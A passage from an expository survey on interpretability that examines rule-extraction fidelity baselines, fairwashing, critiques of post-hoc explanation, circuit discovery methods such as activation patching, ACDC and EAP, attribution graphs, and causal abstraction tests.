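The promoter figures for MofN can't all be correct, since no weighted average of 98% and 10% comes to 99%. The SUBSET row, which should describe the same networks, implies that the networks were wrong on 3% to 6% of the examples, which would put MofN's overall agreement at 93% to 95%. Towell and Shavlik measured agreement on training examples, and each promoter training set had only about 95, so the 10% is based on roughly three to six mistakes per network. The exact figure is uncertain, but all four rows show the same pattern.

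For tasks with two possible answers, one can also calculate agreement on mistakes from published scores, as for TREPAN's heart-disease and promoter trees. Let e be the share of the network's mistakes that the rule repeats. Cases that the network gets right add equally to the rule's fidelity and accuracy, so they cancel out when we subtract one from the other:

fidelity − accuracy = (1 − a)(2e − 1)

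A rule must repeat more than half of the network's mistakes to agree with the network more often than with the correct answers.

### How much agreement to expect anyway

Craven and Shavlik gave no baseline for TREPAN's fidelity, but their accuracy figures are enough to calculate a simple one. Suppose the tree and the network make their mistakes independently, so that a mistake by one is no more likely when the other is wrong. With two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b,

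expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For the voting task, this gives 0.922 × 0.908 + 0.078 × 0.092, or 84.4%. As a second comparison, the table gives the network's accuracy, which is its agreement with the correct answers.

| Task | Expected if mistakes are independent | Network's agreement with correct answers | TREPAN's fidelity | Network's mistakes that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
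| Heart disease | 71.9% | 84.5% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters | 80.5% | 90.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 86.5% | 94.1% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Voting | 84.4% | 92.2% | 95.9% | 83% |

The fidelity scores for heart disease and protein coding look similar, but the first is 22 points above its baseline and the second only 6. The promoter score is 5 points above its baseline. On promoters and protein coding, the correct answers match the network's predictions better than TREPAN's tree does, although they contain no information about the network. Comparing TREPAN with the correct answers is a little unfair, since no small tree could reproduce all of them, but it still shows how much fidelity a rule can have just by being accurate on the task.

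The independence baseline is probably too low, because some cases are hard for any classifier. Suppose two classifiers are always right on the easy 80% of cases, and each is right half the time, independently, on the other 20%. Both have 90% accuracy, so the formula gives 82% agreement. They actually agree on all the easy cases and half of the hard ones, or 90% in total. Shared difficulty could account for all of the promoter tree's five-point advantage.

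A better baseline would be how often the original network agrees with a second network trained on the same data from different starting weights, or with an ordinary decision tree fitted to the correct answers. An extracted rule that agrees with the original network no more often than this has not been shown to capture anything specific to that network.

### Dependence on the test inputs

A fidelity score also depends on which inputs one tests. Bewley points out that, for a network that controls something, one could reasonably test the states the network reaches, the states the extracted tree reaches, or a selection of critical states. These choices generally give different scores. In one set of experiments Bewley describes, the largest trees copied a car-driving policy with over 99.9% accuracy on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

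This dependence remains even when researchers look inside the network, as Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small, two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting, and tested them on predicting the right closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back. The first layer seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second used the depth to find the most recent bracket that was still open.

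Attention works by matching. Each position in the string has a query and a key, which are both lists of numbers, and a position takes most information from the positions whose keys best match its query. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the queries and keys varied most across 1,000 training strings.
- They grouped the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster, an approach they trace back to the extraction of state machines from recurrent networks.
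- They made each position attend only to its single best match.

They then ran each simplified transformer and compared its predictions with the original's. With only four directions left, the two made the same prediction nearly 100% of the time on new strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On patterns absent from training, the original was almost always right, but the simplified version often gave different answers. Anyone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated how accurate the original is on new patterns.

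The single-match version was faithful on both familiar and new patterns, but not on strings nested more than ten deep. On those strings, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version was right slightly more often, which is the bad sign Zhou described.

Friedman and colleagues traced part of the problem to which features survive simplification. The reduced queries and keys still captured coarse properties, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which may be enough for familiar strings. They lost finer distinctions that the transformer needed for unfamiliar ones. Including unfamiliar strings in the sample used for simplifying might help, but the method may still discard a feature that is important to the computation if it accounts for little of the variation.

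They found a similar gap in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one attention head (a unit that performs one such matching operation) at a time, agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head that seemed to copy such words cut agreement on them to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, possibly because other clues in human-written code help predict the brackets.

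### Rules chosen to look fair

If several sets of rules have similar fidelity, someone with an interest in the result can choose the set that suits them. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company could make a discriminatory model look fair this way. In its scenario, a group of people complain about the model's decisions and demand an explanation. The company gives them a short list of if-then rules that matches most of those decisions but treats demographic groups more equally than the model does.

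Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a positive prediction. Raising β makes the search give more weight to apparent fairness and less to fidelity, while λ keeps the list short.

The models in the main experiments were random forests. One predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and its unfairness between men and women was 0.13. LaundryML found a rule list that agreed with it on 90.8% of cases but had an unfairness of only 0.058. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the forest and the least important in the rule list. For a model that predicted whether offenders would reoffend, LaundryML found a rule list with an unfairness between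 racial groups of 0.080, compared with 0.17 for the model, but its fidelity was only 74.8%, which might have made an auditor suspicious.

Explaining one decision at a time made the deception easier. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and for whom unfairness among similar people in the data was above 0.05. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same answer as the model in her case and showed no unfairness among those similar people.

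A rule can have high fidelity to a model and still hide a gap in the model's approval rates. Suppose a model approves 100 of 500 women and 165 of 500 men, a gap of 13 percentage points. A rule that copies every decision except that it approves 65 more women has no gap, yet it agrees with the model on 93.5% of cases. When the two groups are the same size, hiding the gap this way lowers fidelity by only half as many percentage points as the gap itself.

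In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) repeated the attack on several kinds of model, including deep neural networks. They fitted simple weighted-sum models that showed less than half the unfairness of the original models. Fidelity stayed above 92% on the income data, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit default and 81% on reoffending, close to the scores of explanations fitted without a fairness constraint. It also stayed high for people outside the group for whom the explanation was made, so checking fidelity on new cases would not expose the manipulation.

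Aïvodji and colleagues propose calculating the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity explanations. If that range runs from fair to very unfair, then high fidelity is no reason to believe what an explanation implies about discrimination.

### Rudin's objection and the ideal gas law

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not rely on separate explanations for important decisions. She writes that "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the original model completely could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) counts this lack of guaranteed fidelity among the substantive criticisms of such methods.

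Rudin also argues that an explanation can give almost exactly the same answers as a model while using completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. COMPAS might use those two features and not race, and a model that did use race could still match its scores fairly well. If so, the linear model added a dependence that COMPAS lacks, which is the reverse of fairwashing, where the explanation hides a dependence that the model has. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

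The argument about features is stronger than the one about fidelity. In the fidelity argument, an explanation that always gives the model's answers counts as the model itself, but P's formula gives all of Q's answers and describes different steps. A 10% error rate is also less damaging if one knows where the errors occur. A tree that fails only for patients under 20 could still be a reliable guide to a network's answers for older patients.

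Rudin recommends starting with models that people can read. She reports that three rules based on age and number of past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, and argues that simple models often do as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful features. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts this as a strong reason to prefer readable models where their accuracy is comparable. But readability does seem to reduce accuracy in tasks such as image recognition and translation, so the question of how to explain networks remains.

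Fleisher restates the objection as an argument with two factual premises, both of which he accepts: the explanation computes a different function from the original model, and it sometimes gives different answers. But he argues that the explanation can still provide significant understanding. Scientists learn a great deal from models that are false in both ways. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by assuming that its molecules don't interact. They do interact, and the law's predictions are only approximate, but it captures a real pattern and physicists know roughly when it fails. Biologists likewise use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share food.

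On Fleisher's account, an idealization is a useful falsehood that makes a model simple enough to follow, marks some factors as unimportant, and directs attention to one causal pattern among many. He argues that LIME can do the same for a network. For instance, its linear model may show that a loan decision depended mainly on the applicant's debt-to-income ratio.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is no objection, but tests whether the falsehoods in explanation methods are harmless. She uses a standard from the philosophy of science that allows an idealization to distort only what makes no difference to the result in question. The ideal gas law meets this standard at low pressure and high temperature, where the interactions between molecules that it ignores hardly matter. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution failed it because, to save computing time, the model assumed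 that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much further, and so it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. Sullivan concludes that LIME and similar methods often fail the test too, as do methods that look for the smallest change to an input that would reverse a decision. She also cites an experiment in which the best LIME-type method reached only about 85% agreement with the model it was explaining.

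By her standard, whether a rule is adequate depends on the question someone wants to answer with it. MofN deletes weak connections, which may be harmless when the question is which DNA patterns a network generally classifies as promoters, but not when it is why the network makes the mistakes those connections cause. A fairwashed rule list fails because it distorts the difference between groups that the complaint is about.

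Fleisher's comparison with the gas law also assumes that one knows where the idealization breaks down. Friedman and colleagues could not see that limit from the near-perfect score on familiar patterns, and found it only by testing new ones. The causes in Fleisher's examples are features of the input, such as a debt ratio, which one can check by changing the input and rerunning the network. His defence therefore supports P's and Q's formulas equally as accounts of what the two networks respond to, but gives no reason to prefer either as an account of their hidden units.

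## How circuits are found and scored

A decision tree fitted to a network's answers is separate from the network, so someone still has to find its tests inside the network before treating it as the mechanism. A circuit is made of components and connections that are already in the network, but listing them only shows where a computation happens. Finding out what they compute takes further experiments, and the usual scores for circuits don't measure whether those experiments succeeded.

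### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. In a transformer, this list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each position in the text. Each layer takes the total as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the total at the final position determines a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a more probable token.

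Attention heads move information between positions. Each head uses queries and keys to determine where it attends, and Sawant and Krejčí explain that a separate part determines what it copies from there into the residual stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are ordinary hidden layers that transform the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, the model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

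Every output stays in the running total, so each component can directly affect every later one. Researchers draw these influences as edges. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

### Activation patching

Most circuit research relies on one kind of intervention, activation patching, which works as follows.

1. Choose a clean prompt that brings out the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that is similar but changes what the answer depends on.
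2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt, but replace one component's activation with the recorded one.
4. Let everything downstream run as usual, and measure how much the output changes.

When the clean input to network Q is (1, 1) and the corrupted one is (1, 0), patching h2 changes it from 1 to 0 and the answer from 0 to 1. Patching h1 changes nothing, because h1 is on in both cases. The experiment shows that h2 matters for this pair of inputs, but not that h2 computes "both inputs are on".

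Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by copying clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt. The two directions can give different results. Suppose an output is on if either of two components is on, and the clean prompt switches on both. Corrupting one component has no effect, but restoring one in the corrupted run brings the output back. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, used both directions to study how a small model reproduces training text word for word. They found that the circuits that start the recitation can also keep it going, but some circuits can only keep it going once it has started.

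### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used patching to find the best-known circuit in a language model. They tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged 3.56, making the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

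Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, using path patching, which changes what a component sends to chosen receivers and leaves its other connections alone. They then looked for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They ended up with a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
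| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Induction heads | Use that copy to pass on the same position by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the sentence, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
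| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the regular name movers are ablated |

Together, the heads carry out a short rule: find the names, drop any that appear twice, and output the one that is left.

Patching alone did not reveal these roles. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also tested what the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on. Changing the position these heads encoded had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8%. The heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name first occurred, not which name it is, and a list of the circuit's 26 heads would not include this information.

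The rule also predicts a weakness. If an extra sentence repeats "Mary" as well, dropping repeated names leaves nothing to output. GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one 23% of the time when such a sentence was added, but only 0.4% of the time when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. A different rule, "output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause", fits the original sentences equally well but does not predict these errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found the weakness without the circuit. The model also still rated the right name as more likely in 77% of the cases where "Mary" was repeated, so the rule does not fully describe its behavior.

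### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it and measured the average logit difference again. It fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit preserved 87% of the model's performance. But they left all the MLP layers running. Ablating every MLP after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task, so the 87% also depends on components that the circuit does not explain.

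A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still miss half of a mechanism. If a model has two identical sub-circuits, and either one is enough to produce the answer, a circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria. Let C be the circuit, M the whole model, and F the average logit difference.

- **Completeness.** Removing any set of heads K from both the circuit and the model should leave them performing alike, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. In the example, removing the sub-circuit one has found leaves an empty circuit but a working model.
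- **Minimality.** For every head in the circuit, there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter.

Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. Completeness was harder to establish, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst set one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the circuit's entire score. They write that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

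The backup name movers show why completeness matters. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the regular name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, while the full circuit came within 0.46. The simpler circuit would therefore rank higher on faithfulness alone, even though removing random sets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

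### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every edge in place and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it replaces the value carried by each incoming edge, one edge at a time, with the value from the corrupted prompt. It then measures how much further the output probabilities have moved from the original model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

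On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand. ACDC was less reliable elsewhere, where its results depended on the threshold, the measure of performance and, in one case, the order in which it tested edges. It also tended to miss the negative name movers. These components lower the logit difference, so a search that favors a high logit difference is likely to remove them, even though they are part of what the model does.

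Conmy and colleagues also ran the search on control networks whose weights they had reset. All the methods they compared matched the trained networks better than the controls. But two older methods also had some success on the controls, which suggests that these methods can find circuits that don't exist.

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, assumes that the output L changes in a straight line as an edge's activation moves from its clean to its corrupted value:

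estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × slope of L at the clean activation

EAP estimates the effect of every edge at once, using two forward runs and one backward calculation of slopes. It then keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects.

The straight line is often a poor approximation. Suppose L rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1 and then stays flat, and the clean and corrupted activations are 2 and 0. Patching lowers L by 1, but EAP estimates no effect because the slope at 2 is zero. A variant called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Here, the slopes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. Multiplying that by the change of −2 gives −0.8, much closer to the true effect of −1.

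On one small model, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the real patching effects. Even so, EAP was better overall than ACDC at recovering the circuits people had found by hand. This comparison is imperfect because the hand-found circuits may include unnecessary edges and leave out important ones. A circuit can also resemble them without working. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%.

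### What the replacement value removes

A common formula for circuit faithfulness compares the circuit with both the whole model and an empty circuit:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is usually the logit difference, and "empty" means everything is ablated. If the model scores 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 2.9, faithfulness is 2.4/3, or 80%. Faithfulness can be negative or exceed 100% because, unlike fidelity, it is not a share of cases. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit with 348% faithfulness and another with 7%.

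The score depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Suppose a component outputs 11 when a name is repeated and 9 when it isn't, and later components work properly only when they receive a value near 10.

- Zero ablation replaces 11 with 0. This removes the information about repetition, but also a constant that the rest of the model needs.
- Mean ablation replaces it with an average, here 10. The constant survives, and only what varies between prompts disappears.
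- Resampling replaces it with 9, the value from a corrupted prompt. The model receives a value that really occurs, but one that points to a different answer.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, with averages taken over sentences that contain three different names. A name comes next in all these sentences, so the ablated heads could still contribute that information. The 87% therefore concerns how the model chooses between two names, not how it predicts that a name comes next.

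Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit again while varying such choices.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower |
| Ablate at every position in the text, not only those the circuit leaves out | Lower |
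| Calculate the mean from more sentences | Higher |
| Use sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Much higher |

The last change, to the order of averaging and calculating percentages, can alter the score substantially. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.25 for both the model and the circuit, a faithfulness of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 187.5%.

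Miller and colleagues consider edge ablation at specific positions the best match for what Wang and colleagues claimed. With that method, the median score was well over 100%. Scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out and produce a good average. Seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed each used a different combination of methods, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

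Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer built from a known program, in which one edge carries only the position of each token. Resampling leaves this information intact because it is the same for every prompt, so the edge seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, which makes the edge seem essential. The right circuit depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task, and they do not conclude that one kind of ablation is correct. Sullivan's standard for idealizations applies here too, because choosing an ablation means deciding in advance which parts of the computation a description may ignore.

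### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared search methods under fixed conditions. They used four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and tasks that included the indirect-object sentences, two-digit arithmetic and school science questions. They had each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, then plotted faithfulness against size and calculated two scores from the curve. CMD is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best. CPR is the area under the curve, and higher values mean the circuits do better at the task.

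The table gives some of the CMD scores. The first two columns are for the indirect-object task, and a dash means the method required too much compute to run.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1, arithmetic | Llama-3.1, harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge exactly | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
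| EAP with resampling | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG with resampling | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

The better methods easily beat the random circuits, a kind of baseline that most fidelity scores for extracted rules lacked. EAP-IG did best on average. Resampling probably has an advantage over mean ablation here because the benchmark also scores circuits by resampling. Surprisingly, patching each edge exactly did not always beat the estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and note that testing edges separately may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

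CPR can reward a circuit for outperforming the model it is meant to describe. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a later competition based on the benchmark, that a method combining the results of four search methods scored 2.43 on GPT-2 small. A score above 1 means that, on average, the circuits preferred the right answer more strongly than the model did. Zhou's objection to rules that are more accurate than their networks also applies to these circuits. Mueller and colleagues instead recommend CMD for explaining the full algorithm, including the parts that hurt performance.

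Another entry in the competition improved CMD by discarding edges whose estimated effect was positive on some samples of the data and negative on others. Arad and colleagues think this may make a circuit behave more like the whole model. It could also remove edges that do different things in different cases, much as MofN deleted weak connections that caused some of its networks' mistakes.

Later work has made the search easier to reuse. Khadka trained a single program to prune edges for twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small, then applied it to seven new ones without further training. When the task was choosing between "he" and "she", it returned 628 edges that included all seven published components and had a faithfulness of 0.997. Random circuits of the same size failed. Khadka notes that the method automates only the search, "not the interpretation of what each component computes".

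### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLP layers are large units, and each can do many things at once. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues presented a method for breaking MLP layers into smaller units and applied it to an 18-layer language model. They trained a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the layers' outputs from a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Swapping in the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads.

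The method then draws an attribution graph for a single prompt, with nodes that include the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs. An edge's strength is the source feature's activation multiplied by how strongly its output feeds the target feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the calculation holds the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt. Each edge therefore shows only the direct influence of one feature on another. Researchers can label the features by examining the text that activates them, so the graph, unlike EAP's output, comes with suggestions about what each step represents.

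But the features belong to the replacement model, which is fitted to the original much as a distilled tree is. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts, according to *Circuit Tracing*, Knowledge Atlas' summary of the method. The graph accounts for the mismatch with error nodes, which represent the part of an MLP layer's output that the features failed to reproduce. An error node can influence the output, but the graph doesn't show how its value arose. If an important step runs through error nodes, the labelled path beside them may look complete when it isn't. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it couldn't explain why the name movers in the indirect-object circuit attend to "Mary" and not "John", which is the main question about that circuit.

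Researchers therefore test a graph by intervening on the model. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for the method, lets them set a feature to any value and observe how the output changes. If a graph contains a path from "Texas" through "capital" to "Austin", suppressing the "Texas" feature should make "Austin" less likely. A successful test supports that path for that prompt, but it doesn't show that the transcoder divides the computation into the same steps as the original MLP layers, because a feature may push the output in the expected direction even if the original layers produce that output differently. Barez and colleagues warn that the graph may cover only part of the mechanism and often needs heavy pruning and grouping before anyone can read it.

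### Back to readable rules

Some attention heads can be described with if-then rules. Sawant and Krejčí point out that the simplest paths through a transformer resemble skip-trigrams, which are rules about an earlier token, the current token and the next one. For example, "if *Paris* came earlier and the current token is *speaks*, make *French* more likely". One could list such rules for a head and compare the list with the head's weights.

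The list would share a weakness with Craven's conjunctions, which presented one weighted sum as separate rules. A head uses the current and earlier tokens to decide where to attend, but what it copies depends only on the token it attends to. If it attends to "Paris" from both "speaks" and "visits", it promotes "French" after both, and deleting one of these rules from the head would affect the other. Skip-trigrams also don't cover heads that depend on earlier heads, as the name movers do. Shorter lists are possible if heads attend to fewer tokens. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2026 in which Draye and colleagues retrained a language model so that its heads attend to fewer tokens, with performance close to the original's.

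Another approach is to train a transformer with nearly all its weights at zero, so that its circuits are small from the start. According to Barez and colleagues, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this, and in their sparsest models fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Using mean ablation, they confirmed that the small circuits they found were both necessary and sufficient for the behaviours they studied. Sparse weights also give each neuron far fewer inputs, which could make the old weight-based methods practical again. The size of SUBSET's search doubles with every input to a unit, so it is infeasible for thousands of inputs but manageable for ten, provided that the unit's inputs are close to on or off.

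The sparser models were worse at their tasks. Larger sparse models regained some of the lost performance, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult, and training them takes much more computation than training ordinary models. As with González and colleagues' retrained networks, the readable description applies only to the specially trained model.

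In ordinary models, Barez and colleagues wrote in 2026, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. Methods that learn which edges to remove can find smaller circuits than ACDC or EAP, but their results depend more on chance and training settings. Researchers have also begun using EAP-IG to find a separate circuit for each prompt, since complicated requests may each involve a different computation. Barez and colleagues still found no agreed standard for evaluating the results, and propose testing separately whether a circuit is causally responsible, complete, stable and understandable to people.

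## Testing whether a rule matches a network's internal variables

A circuit's faithfulness score doesn't depend on what people think its components compute, so Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to show that some heads in the indirect-object circuit pass on a position rather than a name. Causal abstraction uses such experiments to test a whole rule's causal faithfulness directly. Researchers make matching changes to the rule and the network, then compare their answers.

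*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with an imaginary network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it adds x and y first, then z. Testing this requires two inputs and an alignment, which pairs each intermediate variable in the rule with its own set of units in the network. The network answers the base input, and the source input supplies a replacement value. In an interchange intervention, one runs the network on the source input, records the activations of the aligned units, and puts them into the run on the base input.

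Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). The ordinary answers are 6 and 15. If one swaps the partial sum in the rule, it computes 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12 after the matching swap, that is good evidence for the hypothesis, because 12 is the right answer to neither input. The score over many such swaps is

interchange accuracy = share of base-source pairs on which network and rule agree after the same swap

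The procedure is activation patching, as in a circuit study, but it tests whether the patch changes the output to what the rule predicts, not just whether the output changes.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give the general condition for a rule to match a network. Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the rule's terms must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the rule. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone doesn't determine where in the network each variable is. The alignment specifies the locations by assigning separate units to each variable.

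### The test applied to P and Q

Q's formula, "(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)", has 100% fidelity to both networks. The hypothesis is that one hidden unit stores "x1 and x2", and the alignment pairs this variable with h2. Two on/off inputs give four bases and four sources, so there are 16 base-source pairs. Each list in the table gives the answers for the sources (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), in that order.

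| Base | Rule after the swap | Q after the swap | P after the swap | Pairs on which P agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |

Q agrees with the rule on all 16 pairs, and P agrees on 10. The pair with base (1, 1) and source (0, 0) repeats the earlier intervention of setting h2 to 0. This changes Q's answer to 1, as the rule predicts, but P's answer stays at 0.

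The hypothesis would also fail under any other alignment. P gives the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same hidden state, but "x1 and x2" is false for the first and true for the second, so no map of the hidden layer can recover the variable. Any swap within that layer gives the same result for both inputs, whether they are used as bases or as sources, which limits agreement to 11 of the 16 cells.

Even a score of 11 out of 16 is weak evidence of a match, because a unit that has no effect on the answer can reach it. In the version of P with spare units, one spare unit computes "x1 and x2", but swapping it never changes the answer. If the rule's "x1 and x2" is aligned with that unit, the unit is right on the 11 pairs where the rule predicts no change, and so scores higher than h2. On the five pairs where the rule predicts a change, Q gets all five right, P with h2 gets two, and the spare unit gets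 none. Geiger and colleagues (2021) also singled out the pairs on which the rule's answer changes.

In that study, the networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The rule compares the two sentences phrase by phrase and combines the results. A network based on the language model BERT was right 88% of the time, and an older recurrent network 46%. Geiger and colleagues swapped internal values between every ordered pair of 1,000 examples, making a million swaps for each location in the network. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap between members gave the result the rule predicts. For almost all the variables, this set contained a substantial share of the examples for BERT and far fewer for the recurrent network. Probes detected the relation between two matching phrases at nearly every location tested in BERT,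 but the swaps identified only a few locations where BERT used it.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. It swaps activations in ways that should make no difference if the rule is correct. If a component stores only a certain variable under the rule, the test replaces its activation with one from another input that has the same value of that variable. Components that are irrelevant under the rule get activations from randomly chosen inputs. The test makes both kinds of swap throughout the network at once, and the score is how much of the network's performance remains.

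In ten of the 16 base-source pairs, both inputs have the same value of "x1 and x2". If we swap h2 within those pairs, Q keeps its answer on all ten and P on seven. For example, P answers (0, 1) incorrectly when h2 comes from (0, 0).

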